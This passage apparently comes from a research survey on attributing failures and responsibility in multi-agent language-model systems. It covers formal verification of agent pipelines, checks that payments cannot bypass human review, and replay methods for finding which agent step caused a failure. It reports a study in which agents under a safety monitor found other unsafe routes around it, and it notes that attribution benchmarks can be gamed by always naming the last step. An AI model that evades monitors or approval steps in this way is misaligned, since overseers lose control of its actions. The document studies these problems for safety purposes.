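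The logical assumption of independence can therefore hold even when the usual probability calculation fails. The same 7.3% would result if about one wrong draft in seven were difficult, each reviewer independently had a 73% chance of missing each difficult draft, and neither ever missed the others. For an investigator examining one of these difficult drafts, the relevant figure is 73%, and the reviewer's average of 10% is badly misleading.

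### Verifying small neural networks

Researchers have been able to prove claims about ability only for neural networks much smaller than language models. Akintunde and colleagues studied two aircraft on a collision course, each with nine networks that recommend how to climb or descend. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes, or about 13,000 parameters. A language model with 32 billion parameters is roughly 2.5 million times larger than one of these networks.

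Their method relies on these networks being piecewise linear (made of straight segments). It translates "this pilot has a strategy that keeps the aircraft apart after k steps" into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and gives them to a standard solver. The translation is exact, apart from the solver's small numerical tolerance. With two options for each pilot per step and a time limit of one hour, the tool answered every question about one or two steps in under 45 seconds. One version handled five steps in about ten seconds for two of the four starting positions, but no version handled four steps for the other two. The strategies need not be uniform, so a positive answer does not show that the pilot could have known what to do.

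*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends this line of work to systems with any number of such agents. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) considers networks that choose the actions themselves and remember earlier observations. Each network is frozen, so its observations determine its actions and only the environment's behaviour can vary. The method can prove that a property holds on every path the environment allows. Checking is decidable for a fixed number of steps but undecidable in general without a limit.

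The language has no coalition operators, but it could still express an important part of the payment case. With H treated as the environment, it could express that the policies of D and C lead to the harm whatever H does, which is active responsibility. It could not express that D and C might have prevented the harm, because frozen policies have no alternatives.

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) add chance in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Two sides with opposite goals move through a continuous space that they perceive through neural networks, and either side can represent a whole coalition. The algorithm divides the space into finitely many regions and provably converges to the best result one side can guarantee, measured as a discounted total of rewards. In the example, two cars look for parking on a square that the network divides into 16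 cells. The method assumes that both sides see the full state, and no general algorithm exists for games where they do not.

### Verifying the pipeline around the model

A different approach checks only the software around the language model. Xavier and colleagues extract a graph from an agent system's code. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to a language model, a human approval or the use of a tool, and its edges show which step may follow which. A language model may take any edge that leaves its node, the same generous assumption made earlier about outsiders.

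To check that no payment can bypass human review, the program deletes every human node and searches from the start. Suppose C acts before H in the payment pipeline. Under the lax rule, the graph has an edge from C directly to the payment tool. With H deleted, the search still reaches the tool through D and C, and the program reports this path. Under the strict rule, the search finds no such path. These checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 test workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, but the researchers built these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't measure how common such faults are in practice.

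A clean result means that every path to a payment goes through H. The method ignores what messages contain, so the result doesn't show that H received an honest summary of the draft. Answering questions about responsibility requires more than the graph alone. Labelling each branching point with the agent that chooses there would turn the graph into a game on which the ATL algorithm could run, and at 5,000 nodes that would take little compute. The result would hold only while the graph stays fixed, and some systems add agents during a run.

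*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a method that generates each agent's program from a single plan of who sends what to whom. This rules out deadlock, where agents wait for each other forever. The method works even when a language model writes the plan, but the proof does not yet cover a model that never replies. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the proof language Lean to check that the steps of a workflow fit together under stated assumptions, and to locate failures in a recorded run. Khan proves that a program detects every conflict over shared memory, such as the outdated flight booking, without false alarms, provided that the language model always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, the program may miss conflicts.

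| Source | Subject | Size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | what a coalition can force | 2 pilots, 9 small networks each, up to 5 steps | exact answer, within numerical tolerance |
| Hosseini and colleagues | what fixed neural policies lead to | standard reinforcement-learning test environments | holds on every path; not always decidable without a time limit |
| Yan and colleagues | best result one side can guarantee | 2 cars, 16 cells | converges to the true value, with full observation |
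| Xavier and colleagues | order of steps | up to 5,000 nodes | covers every path in the graph |
| Khan | shared memory | searches with 2 agents and up to 4 operations; 274 proof steps for the code | complete detection if outputs are deterministic |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of this kind and finds no method that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what tasks mean and leaving agents able to do them. In one study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, a firm whose reviewer can stop any single bad payment may still fail to pay its suppliers correctly.

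### Translating requirements into ATL

Even with a good model, someone has to write the formula to be checked. Aruta and colleagues' system translates English into ATL and passes the result directly to a model checker. A parser rejects badly formed formulas, but it cannot detect a well-formed formula that names the wrong coalition.

With only 218 test sentences, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the best small model (84%) and GPT-5.4 (86%) are effectively tied. Training raised the small model's score to 84% from the 46% it got with examples in the prompt.

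These percentages also depend on which model judges the translations. Correct formulas can be written in different ways, so a language model judged whether each translation preserved the meaning. The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with human experts on 82% of a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. GPT-5.4 was much stricter, often rejecting formulas just because they renamed an atom, and scored its own translations at only 63%.

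Translating the description of the system is a separate task. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn written plans into state-transition models and goals, which a model checker then tested. The verdicts were 96% accurate excluding the 7% of cases with unusable output, or about 89% accurate if those cases count as failures. When GPT-5 judged each plan directly, it was right 99.6% of the time.

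The formal approach does produce a model that the vendor, the firm and H's lawyer can all inspect. They would have to inspect it closely, because some of the models GPT-5 produced passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, and a model checker has no access to the plan.

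## Rerunning failed runs to test who could have prevented the failure

Engineers who debug teams of language models start from the log of a failed run and rarely write down a concurrent game structure. They ask which step, had it gone differently, would have prevented the failure. Some only read the log, while others replay the run by restoring it to an earlier point, changing something and letting it continue.

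Replaying a run can show how the other agents would have responded to a change, which the but-for test requires and a log doesn't record. If H is also a language model, an engineer can change C's pass to a block, run H again and see whether H copies the block or passes the payment anyway.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "decisive error" for systems in which exactly one agent acts at each step. If agent i makes a mistake at step t of a failed run, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error when replacing that mistake with a correct action would make the run succeed. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps can change in response to the correction.

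*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the misreading ended up in the final answer. The decisive error is the misreading, not the later steps that repeated it.

"Let the later steps adjust" can mean that the same agents carry on in their usual way, or that the later agents also act correctly. The first reading makes the definition a version of the but-for test with everyone's strategy held fixed. Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests the second, since they adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". But on the second reading, every mistake is decisive as long as the whole team could still have succeeded, even a mistake that a colleague corrected one step later. The first reading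 is more useful, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses it.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have changed, but did not rerun anything to check. In 2025, the best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

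### Scores since 2025

By October 2026, the best step scores had risen to 54.0% on the algorithm-generated teams and 34.5% on the hand-built one. The second figure comes from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

| Correct step named | Algorithm-generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
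| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The differences in the last column are tiny. On 58 runs, 31.0% is 18 correct answers and 32.8% is 19. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs at a time. Naming the agent is easier. Liao and colleagues reach 74.1% accuracy on the hand-built team, and *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.0% on a test portion of the algorithm-generated runs.

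Much of the progress seems to come from better models. The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks which step caused the failure. On the algorithm-generated runs, this finds the right step about 16% of the time with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 50.0% of the time with Jev, the model that Guo and colleagues use. Their own method adds only four points. It estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on, then checks whether the decision used them faithfully. But method can matter too, since Liao and colleagues reach 50.0% with GPT-4o by tracing how errors spread.

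Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain why the task is hard. Once an agent has made an error, later steps inherit it and often look worse than the error itself. A wrong click may seem harmless, while the ten failed attempts to recover from it are conspicuous. Xia and colleagues found that methods often blamed verification agents wrongly, partly because earlier mistakes first become visible when somebody checks them. (These agents were also among the most frequent real culprits.)

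None of the methods in the table reruns the agents. Liao and colleagues ask a model whether a repair would have made the run succeed, and Xia and colleagues' judge also relies on the log. The scores therefore measure agreement with experts who also didn't rerun the agents.

A successor dataset, Who&When Pro, has a firmer basis. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Each inserted error is thus a but-for cause by construction. Such errors are also easier to find. Guo and colleagues locate 80.9% of those inserted into Magentic-One runs, after deleting a field that revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because methods already get nearly all of them right.

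The change from success to failure shows that the inserted error mattered, but someone else, such as a reviewer who missed the error, might still have been able to save the run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

### The earliest error and the last chance

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues name the earliest, a convention that gives them a single label. This favours reviewers, because a failure to catch an error always comes after the error, so reviewers get the blame only for mistakes they introduce themselves. Suppose D, C and H act in turn under the strict release rule, and D's wrong draft gets past both reviewers. Each of the three could have prevented the failure, but only D gets the blame.

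Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define the decisive step differently, as the one that puts success out of reach. The two definitions pick different agents in the payment example, assuming that uncorrected reviewers pass whatever they see:

| Release rule | Errors whose correction alone would have saved the run | Earliest of these | Step that put success out of reach |
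|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (one pass is enough) | D's draft | D's draft | C's pass |
| Strict (both must pass) | D's draft, C's pass, H's pass | D's draft | H's pass |

Many failures have no step that makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by changing a database. After each change, they checked whether a list of correct actions could still produce the right final database. Some change ruled this out in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. Such an agent lets the failure happen at every step, so no particular step can be singled out, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up.

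This makes labelled collections easy to game. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, always naming the last step is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, which beats every method they tried. On failures where replay could confirm a step, the same rule does about as well as chance. Such shortcuts do not explain the scores on Who&When, where always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-built team's runs and always naming the first step is right for 16% of the others.

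*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accepts more than one answer about what caused a failure. In its benchmark of 289 failed runs, three experts independently mark every step they consider a cause of the failure, explain why, and write what the agent should have done. The benchmark then ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. The experts' views differed in up to about 60% of cases. When models answered several times, their answers covered many of the experts' views, and the paper concludes that the earlier low scores were mostly a result of insisting on one answer.

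That may be right, but the experts can disagree for two reasons. Under the strict rule, D, C and H all meet the but-for test, so three experts who each name a different one are all correct. In other cases, the experts disagree about how the work should have gone, for example whether the team should have searched the web before writing code. Counting votes does not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. Rerunning the task with each step corrected in turn can settle the first kind but not the second.

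### Redrawing a step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a structural causal model in which each action is a random draw from the agent's policy. To test step k, the program

1. keeps the recorded actions before step k;
2. lets the same model choose again at step k, from the same state;
3. lets the model continue to the end, and repeats all this many times;
4. compares how often the harm occurs with the recorded run, in which it did occur.

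Shah calls this resampling. It changes only the random outcomes, but it changes them for every later step too. Suppose agent F fetches the invoice, D drafts a payment and C passes every draft. D gets 30% of drafts wrong, whatever F does. In the recorded run, D's draft was wrong.

| Rerun from | Who draws again | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| F's step | F, D and C | 30% |
| D's step | D and C | 30% |
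| C's step | C | 100% |

F looks exactly as responsible as D, because rerunning from F's step gives D a second chance. To correct this, Shah names the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is D's, and calls it the point of commitment. Zhang and colleagues instead name the earliest candidate.

Resampling clears C, and would do so even if C's pass had been essential, because a reviewer that passes everything will pass this draft again however often its step is rerun. Resampling relies on the policy reading of "could have acted otherwise", so it clears an agent that always makes a mistake and implicates one that makes it occasionally. This is tolerable for finding unstable steps but perverse as a test of responsibility. Shah's program can also force C to block, which fits the interface reading, or replace C's model from that step onwards, which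 fits the design reading.

Testing single steps also gives misleading results when a harm requires two errors. Shah tests this with an artificial run in which the outcome is bad only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2 and reduces the probability of harm from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing step 2 alone reduces it to 0.3. The two reductions, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps reduces the probability by only 0.91.

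Shapley values fix the double counting. Let v(S) be the probability of harm when the steps in S stay as recorded and the model redraws the rest. Then v is 0.09 for no steps, 0.3 for either step alone and 1 for both, so each step's share is

½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

The shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program, which estimates the shares by sampling, gave 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that made no difference.

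These shares resemble Mu and Najib's, but Mu and Najib calculate how low the risk could have been if the other agents had done their best, whereas Shah calculates how high it is when they behave as usual. If D is wrong 30% of the time and two reviewers pass everything, then under the strict rule Mu and Najib's method gives each agent 1/3, while Shah's gives D 0.7 and the reviewers 0.

So far Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known answers. The method also requires mocked tools, because a rerun with real ones could send a payment again.

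### Replacing one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether acting on a diagnosis fixes a failed run. A single agent, the worker, handles refunds, cancellations and stock in a simulated online shop. When it fails, another model reads the whole log and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the run to just before that step and checks that every earlier observation matches the recording exactly. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the same worker continue alone, five times.

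Because the worker might have succeeded on a second try without help, Canale and Soulis also run a control, which they call a paired placebo. They restart the run at the same step with the worker's original action, again five times. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The control matters because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the program restarted runs at random steps without changing the action.

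In one case, a worker refunded a customer for late deliveries but did not send a complete email about it. Nine of 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. Seven of these nine repairs worked in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the placebo, so each scored +80 points. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier, which a score based on distance from the right step would count as nearly correct. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the placebo, so it scored −60.

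The main test used 62 failures that the worker tended to repeat and seldom recovered from on restarting. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. No model repaired five of the failures. When Canale and Soulis forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, so naming the last step is a handicap here. (They attribute Naagarajan and Streif's 67–96% to "existing suites", but it comes from three sets that Naagarajan and Streif built themselves.)

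A model can score high without finding the origin of the failure. If a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund may make the run succeed. Canale and Soulis accept either answer, which is consistent with the but-for test.

Five models also acted as live supervisors. They watched runs without being told whether each would fail, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. Four of them had diagnosed the same failures afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 as a diagnoser and +30.6 as a supervisor, a significant gap of 14.5 points when calculated from unrounded scores. As a supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the worker read something, and the worker could then repeat its mistake. The other three models showed no significant gap, so diagnosing failures and preventing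 them are not always different skills.

The distinction still matters for responsibility, because a repair found afterwards shows that a saving action existed, but not that anyone could have recognised it at the time. Similarly, the right code existed when the robber stood in front of the safe, but the robber didn't know it. The live test comes closer to measuring whether the action could be recognised, although it tests this for the supervisor rather than the worker.

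### Restoring the same run

A rerun tests what would have happened in the recorded run only if it restores the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and let a fixed program, not a language model, continue from there. They compared the results with the original run, which had continued without being restored.

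| Result | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies differ from each other | 0 of 24 states | 0 of 24 states |
| Restored copies differ from the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the random stream restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer usually takes its random numbers from a fixed stream determined by a starting number (the seed). The saved snapshots were identical, but they did not record how far into this stream the original run had got. The restored copies therefore began at a different place in the stream and met different tool failures from the original run. They agreed with each other because they all began at the same wrong place, so engineers who test a replay system by comparing copies would wrongly conclude that it works.

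The final grade was the same in all 24 states, so the error would not have changed a verdict here. Nobody has measured how often it would do so with language models, which may change their plans when a tool fails.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem when they reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, databases and final verdict, and this rose to 68 when they reset the random number generator before every interaction. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. Ignoring that text, 66 and 70 runs matched, respectively. But in one run that passed every check under both settings, running the same additional command afterwards wrote different data.

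The but-for test holds chance events fixed, along with the other agents' behaviour. If the bank's server was down on the day of the wrong payment, it must also be down in the rerun. Reruns in which chance events can vary instead measure how often a change would have helped. This is usually all that can be measured for language models on a provider's servers, because the same input can give different outputs even at temperature zero.

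Xia and colleagues raise the related objection that changing one step in a replay alters later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so the verdict may vary between reruns. This is a good reason to repeat each rerun and report a rate, as Shah and Canale and Soulis do. It is a weaker reason to rely on reading the log, because a judge working from the log has to predict the same changes.

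### Matching reruns to formal tests

Each rerun procedure holds some things fixed, changes others, and lets somebody decide how the rest of the run goes. These choices determine which formal test the procedure approximates.

| Procedure | Held fixed | Changed | Who continues | Nearest formal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels (Zhang and colleagues) | steps before the mistake | the mistake, to a correct action | nobody; experts imagine it | but-for, or whether the whole team could still have succeeded |
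| Inserted errors (Who&When Pro) | steps before the error | a correct action, to an error | the agents | but-for, for the inserted error |
| Point of no return (Naagarajan and Streif) | database changes so far | everything afterwards | a list of correct actions | whether the whole team could still have succeeded |
| Resampling (Shah) | actions before the step | the random draw | the same model, with new draws | change in risk, on the policy reading |
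| Shapley estimate (Shah) | any chosen set of steps | the draws at all other steps | the same model | shares of responsibility, compared with usual behaviour |
| Repair (Canale and Soulis) | actions before the step | one action | the same worker | but-for, as a probability |
| Live repair (Canale and Soulis) | actions before the step | one action, chosen without hindsight | the same worker | ability with limited knowledge, for the supervisor |

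A one-step rerun only partly matches the but-for test, which holds the other agents fixed but lets the accused agent change its whole strategy. The rerun changes a single action, after which the accused agent behaves as usual, like the others.

Suppose C passes a wrong payment under the strict rule. C could have prevented the harm by blocking the draft every time, whatever D and H did, so C meets both the but-for test and the strategic test. In the rerun, the engineer changes the pass to a block, but D submits the same draft again and C passes it. The rerun fails, which wrongly suggests that C could not have prevented the harm.

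The opposite error is also possible. In the earlier vote among three reviewers, C fails the strategic test, but changing C's pass to a block stops the payment in every rerun if the others vote as before.

### Groups and strategies beyond the reach of one-step reruns

Under the lax rule, an engineer who corrects one step at a time will find only D. To find the pair C and H, the engineer has to change both passes in the same rerun. Canale and Soulis suspect that some of the failures no model could repair combine several independent mistakes. If so, those mistakes would also have to be corrected in the same rerun.

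Searching for such groups takes many more reruns as the groups get larger. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test average 66 steps, and a run of that length has 2,145 pairs of steps and 45,760 sets of three. These counts don't include the choice of which actions to try at each step. Failing to find a smaller group also doesn't prove that a group is minimal, because a better diagnoser might have found a repair that needs fewer changes.

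Shah's Shapley estimate covers combinations of steps, but it treats each step, rather than each agent, as a player. If C acts at five steps, it counts as five players, and the sum of their shares may not equal the share C would have as one player. The same problem arises with two copies of one reviewing model. Shah's estimate also redraws steps from the models' usual behaviour, so if both reviewers pass everything, it still assigns them no blame as a pair.

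Reruns cannot establish that the strategic test is met, for a more basic reason. The test covers everything the other agents could do, while reruns only sample what they tend to do. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. More reruns would narrow this range, but they would still not test actions that the other agents could take but never do. Reruns are better at showing that a strategy can fail than that it always works. If C's proposed strategy fails once against a permitted choice by H, it does not guarantee safety. An engineer could therefore replace H with a program that searches for permitted choices that make C's strategy fail. If the program finds none, the strategy may still have a weakness.

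Active responsibility is difficult to test for the same reason. To show that D and C made the harm unavoidable, an engineer must hold their actions fixed and try every action open to H. That takes two reruns if H can only pass or block, but trying every message H could write to a colleague is impractical.

If H is a human, the engineer cannot restore H. The engineer can either keep H's recorded decision, which assumes that H would have passed the payment even after seeing C block it, or have a language model play H, which makes the verdict depend on how well the model imitates a person. Results can be sensitive to such a stand-in. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the score of a text-based failure detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.
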